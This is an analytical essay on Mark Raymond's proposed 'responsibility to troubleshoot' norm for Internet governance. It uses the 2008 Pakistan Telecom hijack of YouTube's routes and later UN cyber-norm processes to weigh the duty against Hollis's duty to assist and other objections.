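# Mark Raymond's "responsibility to troubleshoot" in cyber governance

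## Why bans alone cannot protect a network with many rule-makers

The responsibility to troubleshoot (R2T) is a proposed norm under which governments, companies and other organisations would help, in good faith, to fix disruptions to the Internet. Mark Raymond, a political scientist who directs the Cyber Governance and Policy Center at the University of Oklahoma, set it out in *Managing Decentralized Cyber Governance*, an article in the Winter 2016 issue of *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, a journal of the US Air Force.

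Raymond starts from the fact that many separate bodies make rules for one shared network. They all depend on the same infrastructure and protocols, so a decision by one can damage service for people who had no part in it. A ban on harmful conduct may be worth having, but it will not prevent all such damage. The people who run and regulate the Internet therefore also need to agree in advance on how to repair the damage that still occurs. Raymond focuses mostly on unintended damage, and he treats the reasons behind the original decision, good or bad, as irrelevant.

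### Many regimes and no one above them

Raymond bases his account of the problem on regime theory. A regime, as political scientists commonly define it, is the set of principles, norms, rules and procedures that govern one issue area in international affairs, such as world trade or the control of nuclear weapons. A regime complex is a set of loosely linked regimes that bear on the same subject with no single authority above them. Kal Raustiala and David Victor coined the term in 2004, in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, to describe a field where several sets of rules overlapped and negotiators rarely coordinated them.

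The lack of an authority to settle conflicts between rules matters more than the number of regimes. Inside a country, a court, a legislature or an election can decide which of two conflicting rules prevails. As Alter and Raustiala (2018) stress in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, states have no agreed way to do this internationally. A change in one part of a regime complex can also affect the others, whether or not anyone planned it.

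Joseph Nye, the Harvard political scientist, applied the idea to the Internet in *The Regime Complex for Managing Global Cyber Activities* (2014). He drew an oval and filled it with the bodies, agreements and habits that govern some part of cyberspace. Some are technical, such as ICANN (the non-profit corporation that coordinates domain names) and the Internet Engineering Task Force (whose engineers write standards). He also included a UN committee, a cybercrime treaty, an alliance of intelligence agencies, and the private decisions of Internet service providers. Many of the bodies at the edge of the oval, such as the World Trade Organization, deal mainly with other matters.

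Nye then compared seven issues by how well their rules fit together, how many actors accept them, how far states dominate, and how far people comply. He rated domain names and technical standards high on coherence, acceptance and compliance, and espionage low on all three. He concluded that a single regime for all of cyberspace was unlikely any time soon.

Nye was fairly relaxed about the loose links among rule-makers. They allow China and the United States to do business over the Internet while they quarrel about censorship, and a flexible arrangement suits a technology that changes quickly. Raymond worries about the damage that one rule-maker can do to another's users under the same arrangement. The two views are compatible, but Raymond's needs an account of what to do when the damage occurs, which Nye's map does not contain.

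Raymond uses regime theory to argue that authority over cyberspace is scattered and will stay scattered. The norm he proposes in response rests on a different theory, constructivism, which holds that shared expectations about proper behaviour shape what states and other actors do. A norm gives people grounds to criticise or punish those who break it, so Raymond expects it to help even where compliance is far from complete. Because the two arguments rest on different theories, a reader can accept the first and doubt the second. The article documents the scattering of authority in some detail, but its case for the power of norms relies on the constructivist literature and on examples from outside cyberspace, such as the decline of territorial conquest since 1945.

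### Clubs inside clubs

In the early 2010s, journalists, activists and a NATO report called the Internet a commons. Economists use that word for a resource that is hard to exclude people from and that each user depletes, such as a shared pasture or a fishery. The danger to a commons is overuse. Raymond rejected the label in an earlier article, *Puncturing the Myth of the Internet as a Commons* (2013), arguing that it is not hard to exclude people from the Internet and that users do not deplete it.

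One person's use of the Internet can slow down another's at busy times, but Raymond regards this depletion as a local problem with known solutions, because operators can build more capacity, improve the protocols that route traffic, or charge by usage. Globally, each new user makes the network more valuable to the rest. Exclusion is also common. Governments block sites, and those of Egypt and Myanmar have temporarily shut down Internet service. Newspapers put up paywalls, and an attacker with modest skill can flood a website with requests until nobody else can reach it. Most of the infrastructure is private property, and somebody pays for every connection, even when a café offers it free to customers.

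A club good is excludable and mostly non-rivalrous, like satellite television. Raymond describes the Internet as a set of nested clubs. Everyone online belongs to the club of all Internet users, the club of users in some country, and the club of some service provider's customers. National rules come mainly from legislation, regulation and courts, while a provider's rules come from its contracts and terms of service. Nobody can opt out of these three clubs, and most people belong to many more.

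In a network of nested clubs, the policy problem is that a club can make a rule for its own members that breaks something for everyone else, whereas in a commons the problem would be people taking too much. Raymond's 2013 article concluded that each club should avoid harming the others' use of the network, and that when harm occurs anyway, someone should fix it quickly. The phrase "responsibility to troubleshoot" appears in that article, three years before the article that developed it, along with the example that best illustrates it.

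### The YouTube outage of 24 February 2008

In February 2008 the government of Pakistan ordered the country's Internet service providers to block YouTube. Providers usually do this by installing a filter that drops traffic to the site's addresses. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin wrote the same day, in *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008), that Pakistan Telecom had instead set up its own machines with YouTube's addresses, so that its customers' requests would end there. Brown, Underwood and Zmijewski (2008), in *The Day the YouTube Died*, a presentation by engineers at the monitoring firm Renesys, thought it more likely that the company had simply pointed those addresses at nothing. On either account, Pakistan Telecom had created a new route to YouTube inside its own network, and a route, unlike a filter, can spread to other networks.

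It can travel because of how the Internet's separate networks find one another. Each network uses a system called the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and the neighbours may pass the announcement on. When two announcements cover the same address, a router follows the one for the smaller, more specific block. YouTube was announcing a block of 1,024 addresses, 208.65.152.0/22. Pakistan Telecom's new route covered 256 of those addresses, 208.65.153.0/24, including those of YouTube's web servers. Any router that received both announcements would send YouTube's traffic to Pakistan.

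The minute-by-minute record comes from *YouTube Hijacking* (2008), a case study by RIPE NCC, the registry that hands out Internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East. All times are in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:47 | Pakistan Telecom announces the 256-address block to its upstream provider, PCCW Global, which passes it on to the rest of the Internet |
| 18:49 | The false route reaches its widest spread |
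| 20:07 | YouTube announces the same 256-address block |
| 20:18 | YouTube announces two blocks of 128 addresses each |
| 20:51 | Pakistan Telecom's network number appears an extra time in the false route, which makes the path longer and less attractive to routers |
| 21:01 | PCCW Global withdraws the routes that originated with Pakistan Telecom |

The false route spread because PCCW accepted it without checking. BGP relies on networks trusting their neighbours' announcements. CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube* places the failure at the link between Pakistan Telecom and PCCW, where a provider should confirm that its customer holds the addresses it announces. Once PCCW repeated the announcement, other operators had little reason to doubt it. Brown and colleagues counted 97 networks carrying the route less than two minutes after it was first seen spreading.

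YouTube took about 80 minutes to respond, and its first response, announcing the same block as Pakistan Telecom, only half worked. Routers choose between announcements for an identical block by other criteria, such as the shorter path, so networks closer to Pakistan Telecom kept sending traffic there. YouTube then announced the block's two halves, which should have beaten the false route wherever they arrived, but many networks ignore announcements for blocks that small. RIPE NCC later found that 105 of the networks feeding its monitoring system had a route to the 256-address block, while only 21 had a route to one of the halves. The outage ended after two hours and fourteen minutes, when PCCW, Pakistan Telecom's supplier, cut off the source. YouTube and PCCW did the repair, while the head of Pakistan's telecommunications regulator denied responsibility and suggested a malfunction elsewhere.

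The case fits Raymond's description closely, because a national club made a rule for its own members, carried it out clumsily, and cut off members of every other club. His other examples of policies with side effects fit less well. The European "right to be forgotten", for example, lets people ask search engines to remove results about them. Whatever its merits as law, it does not stop networks from exchanging traffic.

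One defence against this kind of hijack could lead networks to overuse a shared resource, which counts against Raymond's dismissal of the commons. A network could announce all its addresses in 256-address blocks, so that an intruder would have trouble announcing anything more specific. Brown and colleagues estimated that if every network did this, the global routing table would grow to about ten million entries, more than the routers of the day could have handled. Each network would gain a little protection but add to the load on everyone's routers, much as a commons becomes overused. Raymond could reply that operators can refuse to carry small blocks, as many already do, and that this is another form of exclusion. Still, his description of overuse as a "largely non-existent problem" is too strong for the routing table.

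### What bans have achieved, and where a cyber ban runs out

Raymond takes bans seriously as a response to harmful conduct, and he rejects the idea that states do whatever they can get away with. A prohibition regime, a set of international rules banning a kind of conduct, can change behaviour even where enforcement is patchy. States have bound themselves not to commit genocide or torture. They have banned chemical weapons, with extensive inspections, and also biological weapons, though without any inspections. Bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions followed, but efforts to control the trade in small arms have been less successful.

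Raymond sees the beginnings of something similar in cyberspace. The oldest example is the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, whose parties agree to align their criminal laws on computer crime and to help one another investigate it. Another is the UN expert group, which in 2015 proposed voluntary norms for state conduct and noted established legal principles for armed conflict.

The third is a pledge that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in September 2015 that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer for commercial advantage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*, the two sides also agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity and to review their performance twice a year. The pledge thus combined a ban with a small promise of assistance,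 the combination Raymond recommends. He acknowledged that analysts were reporting further Chinese intrusions within weeks, and thought the pledge's value might lie in giving others a public standard to hold China to.

Raymond gives two groups of reasons why bans will fall short. The first concerns the difficulty of reaching agreement. Successful bans usually target conduct that people find revolting, and the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink found that campaigners do best where innocent people suffer bodily harm and a short causal chain leads back to whoever caused it. The theft of a product design harms a company, through a sequence of events that few voters or ministers could follow. Some governments may think it admirable to help national firms in this way. Security agencies want to keep malicious code for their own operations, even if they would like others to give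 it up. Bans also lack convincing champions, because revelations about American surveillance weakened the US government's case and many companies would rather not admit to being robbed.

The second group of problems makes a ban hard to put into practice once states have signed it. It is hard to show who carried out an attack. The tools are cheap, widely available and have legitimate uses. Treaties bind only states, but private companies own most of the infrastructure and private individuals can cause serious disruption. Raymond adds that an unenforceable formal rule may do harm, because violators can point to widespread disobedience as proof that no one really believes in it.

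Raymond is right that treaties bind only states, but this matters less than it seems, because a treaty can oblige states to legislate for everyone in their territory, as the Budapest Convention does. The convention has also spread further than his description suggests. He counted 47 ratifications, mostly by rich democracies; the Council of Europe's *Papua New Guinea becomes the 82nd Party to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) records 82 parties in May 2026. About 85 percent of states have drawn on the convention's structure or concepts in drafting their own laws, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*. Raymond's stronger point is that if every incident produces formal requests between governments, even wealthy states may struggle with the workload, and poorer ones certainly will.

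Raymond's worry about unenforceable rules is in tension with his belief that norms help even when people often break them. He deals with this by confining the worry to formal treaties and endorsing informal bans, which take little effort to promote. That seems right, but informal bans and the responsibility to troubleshoot then draw on the same theory and share its weaknesses. Anyone who thinks states will ignore a norm against commercial espionage has the same grounds for thinking they will ignore a norm of helping with repairs. The two differ in coverage. The Convention's offences require intent and the US-China pledge concerns deliberate theft, so neither would have applied to Pakistan Telecom if, as seems likely, the company never meant its route to leave the country.

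### A world of angels

Practical difficulties aside, Raymond argues that a simple ban would probably be insufficient "even in a world of angels", because the Internet is vast and open, anyone may attach something new to it without asking permission, and well-meant actions have unforeseen effects.

If a rule forbids deliberate interference with other people's networks, accidents will continue as before even if everyone obeys it, because honest engineers can still mistype a configuration. If the rule forbids the harm itself, as "do no harm" does, people who try to comply will sometimes fail, because they would have to predict the behaviour of a system that no one fully understands. Under either rule, some problems will still need fixing, and to that extent Raymond is correct.

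But a rule can also require precautions. RIPE NCC concluded that operators can stop false announcements from spreading by configuring their networks properly. If PCCW had followed a rule requiring every provider to check its customers' announcements, YouTube would have gone offline only in Pakistan. Raymond briefly mentions better technical standards, but he mostly contrasts prohibition with repair, and his most vivid example, the YouTube outage, was a failure of prevention.

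Precautions also have limits. Brown and colleagues recommended that providers filter their customers, but warned that accurate filters for large neighbouring networks are hard to build and that the routers of 2008 struggled with long lists. Filters may also block a correction. Ulevitch (2008), in *RIPE NCC publishes case study of hijack*, suspected that strict filtering had kept YouTube's own providers from accepting its corrective announcement at 20:07. The mechanism is plausible, but the Renesys log makes it doubtful in this incident, since it shows several large networks dropping the false route within seconds of the announcement. Other faults escape every precaution that people know to take. No ban would have found Heartbleed, the flaw in widely used encryption software that came to light in 2014, which Raymond discusses for other reasons. Prevention therefore reduces accidents but does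 not eliminate them, and the claim about angels holds in that weaker form.

The thought experiment makes a good case for contact lists and rehearsed procedures, but not for a *responsibility* to help. Angels would help anyway, but they would not know whom to call or what to do first. This was a real gap in 2008, when Brown and colleagues judged most networks too poorly connected to the community of operators to get prompt action even after an alarm. The case for a duty has to rest on the fact that, in the real world, a company that could help may have a reason not to.

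Even there, cooperation often happens without an international norm of troubleshooting. In *Internet Security and Networked Governance in International Relations*, Mueller, Schmidt and Kuerbis studied routing security and the response to Conficker, a large network of hijacked computers, and found that voluntary collaboration was the prevalent form of governance in both. PCCW was under no such norm when it withdrew its own customer's routes. The record of that evening doesn't show whether one would have made it act before 21:01.

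## What the duty requires, who owes it and why

Raymond's proposed norm would require every relevant actor to help, in good faith, whenever something threatens the stability or interoperability of cyberspace. Interoperability is the ability of separately run networks to exchange traffic by following common standards. Under this norm, PCCW would have owed the rest of the Internet an honest effort to stop the false route. An operator that tries honestly and fails has still complied. The duty also applies to actors who did not cause the problem. It does not require anyone to change the policy behind a disruption, so Pakistan could have kept blocking YouTube at home.

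Raymond concludes his article by saying that states, international organisations, technology firms, large commercial users of the Internet and relevant civil-society groups would bear the duty. Earlier in the article, he assigns it to states and firms, while other organisations with useful means take it on voluntarily. The two passages do not quite match, because a group that may decline the task hardly has a duty to do it. The earlier version seems more sensible for volunteers with little money. Raymond mentions private individuals when he asks who might be responsible, but he includes them in neither list.

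The duty has to cover firms because they own most of the infrastructure and many states lack the expertise. States run large networks of their own, regulate other people's, and set up agencies to help victims, and any of these activities can break something abroad. Raymond leaves open whether the network operators in a country would be responsible individually or jointly. This matters because each operator can leave a shared duty to the others.

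### Treating disruptions as accidents

Because it is often hard to tell whether a disruption was intentional, Raymond argues that governments and firms should presume in their public statements that it was not. Their investigators can still suspect anyone. He expects the presumption to reduce hostility and escalation. He also expects it to expose bad actors, because a refusal to help may give third parties *prima facie* evidence (evidence that stands unless rebutted) that the refuser intended the damage or at least welcomed it.

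The 2008 outage shows why the first benefit matters. That evening, engineers on the North American Network Operators' Group mailing list argued about Pakistan's motives. One thought a mistake by stressed staff was more likely than malice. Byrnes (2008), in *YouTube IP Hijacking*, replied that Pakistan no longer deserved the presumption of innocence, and that networks should reject every route passing through Pakistan Telecom until the company fixed the fault and explained how it would avoid another. He sent this at 21:06 UTC, five minutes after PCCW had ended the outage. His remedy would also have harmed other Pakistani networks that reached the world through Pakistan Telecom. RIPE NCC noted that PCCW left those networks' routes in place.

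For routing faults, the presumption is probably also true most of the time. After the United States captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, a security newsletter drew attention to a route leak (an announcement that spreads further than it should) from Venezuela's provider CANTV on 2 January. In *A closer look at a BGP anomaly in Venezuela*, a post for the network company Cloudflare, Herdes counted eleven leaks by CANTV since the start of December. He thought the pattern pointed to poor configuration, though no one could be certain. APNIC's *Ephemeral leaks and automated BGP route leak detection* (2026) went further and classed as "ephemeral" many, perhaps most, of the leaks that Cloudflare's monitoring service reports.

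Competent companies cause leaks too. Herdes and Strickx (2026) disclosed in *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* that an automated configuration error at Cloudflare's Miami data centre pulled in other networks' traffic for 25 minutes. None of this evidence concerns malicious code or floods of requests aimed at one website, which are much less likely to be accidents. Raymond's presumption covers those cases as well, but only the danger of escalation can justify it there.

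### What a refusal proves

The second benefit is less certain, because a refusal to help is evidence of bad intent only to the extent that guilty parties refuse more often than innocent ones. Innocent parties have many reasons to refuse. A small operator may have nobody on duty who understands the fault. Privacy law may forbid a company from handing over its logs, and a security agency may keep quiet because any answer would reveal what it can see.

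In its 2021 report, the United Nations expert group said that a state should offer whatever help its capacity and resources allow, but that nobody should expect it to guarantee a result. It added that an incident's origin in a country does not by itself make that country's government responsible.

An attacker can answer the phone, promise an investigation and do nothing. If Raymond's norm took hold, attackers would have more reason to pretend to cooperate, and open refusals would come increasingly from the weak and the disorganised. Even the YouTube case was ambiguous in one respect. At 20:51 the false route became longer, which made routers less likely to use it, but it stayed up for another ten minutes. The change may have been a clumsy attempt at repair, but an observer could not have distinguished it from a token one.

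Prolonged silence, or a refusal without any reason, is better evidence of bad faith than a failure to fix the problem, because almost any government or company can at least acknowledge a notice. The UN group said that a state notified of harmful activity on its territory should acknowledge the notice, and that doing so does not mean accepting the accusation. Raymond's wording allows this narrower inference, since he says only that refusal "may" provide evidence, but he does not say which excuses would rebut that evidence.

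### Who would have owed what in 2008

Raymond does not work through the YouTube outage in these terms, but the norm is general enough to apply. Pakistan Telecom would have owed the most. It should have withdrawn the route or confined it to its own network, and answered anyone who called about it. PCCW could end the outage alone, so it should have quickly checked its customer's announcement and then withdrawn it. The Pakistani government could keep its ban, but it should have helped get Pakistan Telecom to act. Its regulator's denial of responsibility is hard to reconcile with good faith if the regulator issued it before checking.

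YouTube was the victim, but as a large technology firm it would also have had the duty. It owed other operators a clear account of which addresses were its own, which its corrective announcements partly provided. Operators elsewhere had a smaller duty to drop the false route once they had reliable information about it.

Raymond does not indicate in the article how quickly any of them had to act. PCCW did what the norm would have required, but only after more than two hours, and without a deadline it is unclear whether that would have counted as compliance.

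### Two grounds for the duty

Raymond derives the obligation in two ways from his picture of the Internet as nested clubs. The first is reciprocity between clubs, in which each refrains from disruptive conduct in return for an assurance that the others will do the same. The second is that all Internet users belong to one club, and its members owe something to each other simply as members. He thinks reciprocity will persuade more people, because few feel strong loyalty to humanity as a whole and most are attached to smaller groups. The appeal to common membership fits better with human rights.

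As Raymond words it, though, reciprocity supports a duty of restraint, while the responsibility to troubleshoot is a duty of repair. People can agree not to harm each other without agreeing to help repair damage. In *A Mutual Aid Treaty for the Internet*, Zittrain (2011) gives a reason to help as well. He argues that ships answer distress calls, even from competitors' vessels, partly because they may be the next to need help. Banding together makes sense as long as nobody knows who the next victim will be.

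That argument is weaker when everyone knows who will usually give the help. A large operator with skilled staff will give far more assistance than it receives from a small provider in a poor country. Raymond says that the substance of the obligation is the same on either ground, but reciprocity would allow the operator to turn away those who never help others, including those with nothing to offer in return, while common membership would not.

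### The responsibility to protect

The name of Raymond's norm echoes the "responsibility to protect", a commitment that heads of state and government made at a UN summit in 2005. The text, reproduced in the United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect*, says that each state must protect its populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. (Raymond's summary omits ethnic cleansing.) Other states should encourage and help it to do so. If a state manifestly fails, the others are prepared to act together through the Security Council, which can authorize the use of force.

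Raymond calls the analogy with the responsibility to protect imperfect and uses the differences to define his own norm. Only states and the international community bear the responsibility to protect, whereas firms and other organisations would share the responsibility to troubleshoot. A state owes protection first to the people it governs, but it would owe troubleshooting equally to citizens and foreigners because it would be helping to repair a global communications system. Companies also have no citizens to whom they could owe a special duty.

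The norms also differ in what others may do when someone fails to meet the responsibility. Raymond's version authorises only peaceful, cooperative means. Forcible action would require convincing public proof of who was to blame, which investigators often cannot supply. An attack on the wrong party would leave the disruption in place and invite retaliation. He also doubts that any conduct in cyberspace is grave enough to compare with genocide, and expects that anything approaching it would first trigger the UN Charter's rules on self-defence and collective security.

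These are good reasons, but they leave the norm without a last resort. Raymond relies on criticism and sanctions against those who refuse to help, without saying which sanctions would count as cooperative. Disconnection is hard to classify because PCCW used no force when it withdrew its customer's routes, yet it did not need the customer's cooperation either. Raymond does not say where repair ends and punishment begins, but it would be reasonable to count removing a faulty route as repair and blocking a whole network, as Byrnes proposed, as punishment.

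### Responsibility while troubleshooting

People who fix a network often see other people's private information. To clean up a botnet, a set of computers that criminals control remotely, investigators may need access to computers that belong to innocent people in other countries. During the YouTube outage, requests from around the world went towards Pakistan, and anyone who logged them to diagnose the fault could also have collected the addresses of people trying to reach the site.

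Raymond adds a "responsibility while troubleshooting", which would commit helpers to following best practices for protecting sensitive data. He worries in particular that police and security agencies could gain too much power while making repairs. His model is Brazil's "responsibility while protecting", a proposed set of limits on those who intervene under the responsibility to protect. Such interventions mainly endanger people's physical safety, whereas troubleshooting endangers their privacy and digital rights.

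The 2021 UN report contains a related rule that states giving assistance should not use the opportunity for malicious activity against the state that asked for it or a third state. That rule protects governments, while Raymond's companion norm would protect the people whose data the helpers see. His norm also affects what he can infer when a company refuses help. The refusal may look like bad faith, but distrust of the helper is a fair reason for it unless helpers have accepted limits on what they may do with their access. Raymond leaves the content of those limits to later consultation.

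### Hollis's duty to assist

In a footnote, Raymond calls his idea similar to one from Duncan Hollis, a professor of international law at Temple University. In *An e-SOS for Cyberspace*, a 2011 article in the *Harvard International Law Journal*, Hollis proposed that states adopt a duty to assist victims of the most severe cyberthreats. He modeled this duty on the distress call at sea, which obliges anyone who hears it to give what help they reasonably can.

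Hollis arrived at a duty to help the injured by ruling out the alternatives. Attackers are hard to regulate because they are usually anonymous, and political and economic obstacles had so far blocked both regulation of the technology and security requirements for potential victims. In *An e-SOS for Cyberspace* (2010), an Opinio Juris post about his draft, he explained that the injury triggers the duty, whether it comes from a computer error, a crime or a foreign government. His proposal and Raymond's therefore both work without identifying a culprit, but they differ in most other respects.

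| | Responsibility to troubleshoot | Duty to assist |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A threat to stability or interoperability | A call for help from the victim |
| Severity | No stated threshold | Only the most severe threats |
| Who must help | All relevant actors | Those whom states designate, for example because the attack crosses their networks |
| Form | Soft law, at least at first | International law |

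Hollis would judge severity by a threat's timing, scale and indirect effects. A sudden failure of the control systems across the US power grid would qualify because it would be immediate, widespread and probably deadly. He found Operation Aurora a harder case, because Google suffered losses in the intrusion but nobody died and no wider system failed. States could also define severity by target, so that the duty covers any computer trouble at places such as hospitals or nuclear power plants. The YouTube outage would probably fall outside his duty by either test. It was immediate and global, but its indirect effects were slight. Raymond's norm therefore covers a large class of disruptions that Hollis deliberately left out.

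### The objections of 2011

Law professors Eric Jensen and Jonathan Zittrain responded to Hollis's proposal in a 2011 online symposium, five years before Raymond published his own. Much of what they said also applies to Raymond's.

In *Eric Jensen responds to Duncan Hollis*, Jensen argued that a nearby ship has both the duty and the ability to help, while distant ships have neither. Physical proximity sets no such limit for computers, because an expert on the other side of the world can help as easily as one next door. Hollis had suggested relying on technical proximity instead, so that a provider must help stop an attack that crosses its network. Jensen objected that during an incident the victim often does not know what the problem is or where it comes from, and so cannot tell who is technically close.

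In *Duncan B. Hollis Responds to Professors Eric Jensen and Jonathan Zittrain*, Hollis pointed to his suggestion of tiers, in which a few first responders could call on others if they couldn't handle the threat. The objection Hollis was answering applies more strongly to Raymond's proposal, which names far more potential helpers and offers only the word "relevant" to choose among them. Raymond could also use tiers, which work well for routing faults. Public routing data showed within minutes that the false route to YouTube ran through PCCW. Tiers would work less well for malicious code of unknown origin.

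Jensen's second objection was frequency. He argued that few ships ever send or answer a distress call, while cyberattacks are constant, so capable helpers would soon be overwhelmed. He feared that the US National Security Agency would become the first line of defence for much of the world. Hollis answered that distress at sea is more common than Jensen supposed, since the US Coast Guard received 31,562 distress calls in 2003, and that his duty covered only severe threats. The Coast Guard figure gives his case limited support, because a coast guard is a standing public service and most of those who would owe his duty are not, so his defence rests mainly on the limit to severe threats.

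Raymond's version has no such limit, which is the most damaging objection to it. CANTV alone leaked routes eleven times in little more than a month. He could reply that good faith allows helpers to set priorities and that many leaks end before anyone could respond. In practice that would amount to a threshold, and it would be better to state one explicitly. The duty might begin, for instance, once a disruption has crossed a border and continued after the responsible network was notified.

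Jensen also doubted that helpers would want to expose their best technology, or that victims would be comfortable with what a helper might see or leave behind in their systems. Hollis replied that victims need not call for help, and that helpers could state in advance what they would provide and on what conditions, as states already do for nuclear accidents. The worry about exposing technology has less force for the accidents that most concern Raymond, because withdrawing a bad route reveals no secrets. But Raymond's norm doesn't give victims the right to stay silent that Hollis's proposal does. A victim can also be a "relevant actor", so a company that would rather hide a breach might have a duty to discuss it. Jensen's longer reply, *A Response to Duncan Hollis, An e-SOS for Cyberspace*, lists attribution as a fourth difficulty.

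In *Jonathan Zittrain responds to Duncan Hollis*, Zittrain worried instead that people would respond too slowly to distress calls when attacks are fast and numerous, because they must first decide whether the situation is bad enough and whether helping might make them targets. He also warned that minor incidents could grow into major ones if states attached the distress label to certain targets regardless of the damage. He preferred mutual aid built into software. Under his "mirror as you link" scheme, websites would store copies of the pages they link to and show them when the originals were unreachable. Participation would be voluntary, but if a site refused to store copies for others, they might not store copies for it. Zittrain also distrusted centralised, government-led security schemes because they make censorship easier.

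Hollis liked the scheme but thought it dealt only with denial-of-service attacks. It would have done little in 2008, because a stored copy of a YouTube page might have spared users some frustration but would not have removed the false route. Zittrain's fear of escalation is also less of a problem for Raymond, who starts by presuming an accident and authorises no coercion.

Hollis's other reply to Zittrain poses a bigger problem for Raymond. Hollis argued that community norms work among like-minded people, but the Internet's users now include rival armed forces and politically motivated hackers. He added that law can secure commitments in advance from states that would otherwise not cooperate. Raymond chose soft law because it is easier to negotiate and revise, and because companies can take part. But soft law also makes it easy for reluctant governments and firms, for whom a duty matters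 most, to stay out.

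## How the duty would be carried out, and what has happened since 2016

Governments had already written some soft law on assistance when Raymond's article appeared. In 2015 the UN expert group proposed that states should "respond to appropriate requests for assistance" from a state whose critical infrastructure was under malicious attack. It also proposed that states should respond to requests to curb such attacks coming from their own territory. Raymond wanted to build on these norms, but his plan also depends on incident response teams and on funding that does not give funders too much influence.

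### Requests between governments

Hollis believes that his duty to assist helped produce the norms. In an interview with Temple Law School, he recalled presenting the idea to senior US officials at a workshop on cyber norms, and said that some people then tried to turn it into something governments could use. The Dutch government invited him to present it again at a global conference in 2015, and the expert group's report followed that summer. This account is plausible, but it comes from Hollis himself and slightly overstates the result. He described the norm as one under which states "have to assist", but it is voluntary and covers only responding to appropriate requests. Raymond's article could not have influenced the report, which came out more than a year earlier.

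Raymond called the norms promising but too narrow. They protect only critical infrastructure, which excludes most firms and citizens, and they cover only malicious acts, not the accidents that most concern him. The YouTube outage would probably have met neither condition. He also complained that nobody had settled what counts as an "appropriate request" or as critical infrastructure.

The complaint about critical infrastructure still holds. Herpig (2025), in *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations*, points out that governments claim the right to decide for themselves what counts as critical, that their choices vary widely, and that many do not publish them. German law designates only some hospitals, so on a literal reading the UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure would not cover an attack on a smaller one, even if patients died. A government could use the same gap to avoid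 helping such a hospital.

The expert group's 2021 guidance clarified what a decent response looks like by asking states to acknowledge notices and help within their means. It kept the existing limits to malicious acts and critical infrastructure.

### A directory of contacts

A government that wants help must know whom to ask. In 2022 a UN working group open to all member states agreed to set up a global directory of national contact points, an idea that expert groups had discussed since 2013. When the directory opened on 9 May 2024, 92 states had nominated a contact, according to *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni 2026), a chapter for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. According to UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory*, the number had passed 120 by October 2025, which left about 70 UN members outside the directory.

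In June 2024 UN staff emailed each contact the first "ping", a request to confirm receipt within 24 hours. They ran the first simulation exercise with UNIDIR and the International Telecommunication Union in March 2025. Governments have not yet agreed on a standard form for messages between contacts.

The directory supplies part of what was missing in 2008, when many network operators had no quick way to reach each other. It would have done little to end the YouTube outage, though, because it lists contacts for governments, and the companies that could end the outage were Pakistan Telecom and PCCW. The outage also lasted only two hours, so a contact who answered well within the 24 hours of a ping test could have missed it entirely.

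Some delegations suggested adding contacts for the private sector. Dominioni reports that other delegations, such as those of China and the United States, were cautious about the idea. The working group's final list of eight voluntary measures includes partnerships with companies but does not make cooperation between response teams a separate measure, although several governments, including Pakistan's, had spoken in favor of such cooperation.

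Some states also objected to using the directory for political assessments of other states' conduct. Their objection is understandable, because few states will join a directory that is also used to judge them. But Raymond expects a government's reputation to suffer if it refuses to help, and that requires someone to notice the refusal and publicize it. A confidential channel that governments may not use to judge one another will produce little public evidence of refusals.

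### A permanent forum run by states

The working group finished in July 2025 by agreeing on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which the General Assembly then endorsed. It replaces a series of temporary bodies. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* counts six rounds of the expert group since 2004 and two of the working group. The Mechanism, chaired by El Salvador, will meet for two separate weeks each year, in five-year cycles that end with a review conference (Global Partners Digital, 2026).

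The UN Global Mechanism's organisational session in March 2026 ended without agreement on the agenda or on who would help the chair, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. The first substantive session took place from 20 to 24 July. A Russian account, NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), emphasises Russia's call for legally binding agreements and for changes to the contact directory. The Mechanism's two thematic groups, one on specific security challenges and one on helping states build capacity, are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026.

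The Mechanism's participation rules make it not well suited to a duty that companies would share. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, businesses and civil-society groups may attend the main sessions, speak at set times and submit papers, but only states negotiate and decide. Any state can object to an organisation that lacks formal consultative status at the UN, without explaining why. If talks do not resolve the objection, the organisation can be admitted only by consensus.

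Governments could still use the Mechanism to recommend that companies help with repairs. But the companies would not have helped write that norm, and Raymond favoured soft law partly because it would let companies take part in making it.

### Response teams and the clearinghouse

Raymond expected incident response teams, which handle computer security emergencies, to do much of the practical work. Their global association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), dates from 1990. In 2016 it had few members in Africa and the Middle East, and its members in poorer countries generally lacked money and expertise. Raymond wanted FIRST to offer more training, press for new teams where there were few, and explain itself to firms that had never needed a response team before, namely those that make or buy everyday objects that now connect to the Internet.

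Raymond's most specific proposal was a global clearinghouse. It would notify others of disruptions and do what he called "handshaking", which means connecting a party in trouble with verified, trustworthy groups that have the skill and willingness to help. He suggested that governments might encourage or even require companies to use it, instead of or alongside private arrangements. The UN directory only partly overlaps with this proposal.

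| | Raymond's clearinghouse | UN directory |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Any party affected by a disruption | Governments |
| Incidents | Disruptions and other harmful conduct | Computer security incidents |
| Service | Notifies others and finds a helper | Shows whom to contact |
| Helpers | Vetted groups that are willing to act | None assigned |

The clearinghouse is Raymond's best answer to Jensen's objection that nobody can tell which of many possible helpers should act. It would find someone suitable, so a victim would not need to know who was technically close. However, matching victims with willing helpers does not require a duty to help. The duty would matter for actors that nobody can replace, such as PCCW in 2008, and a clearinghouse can only pass a request on to them.

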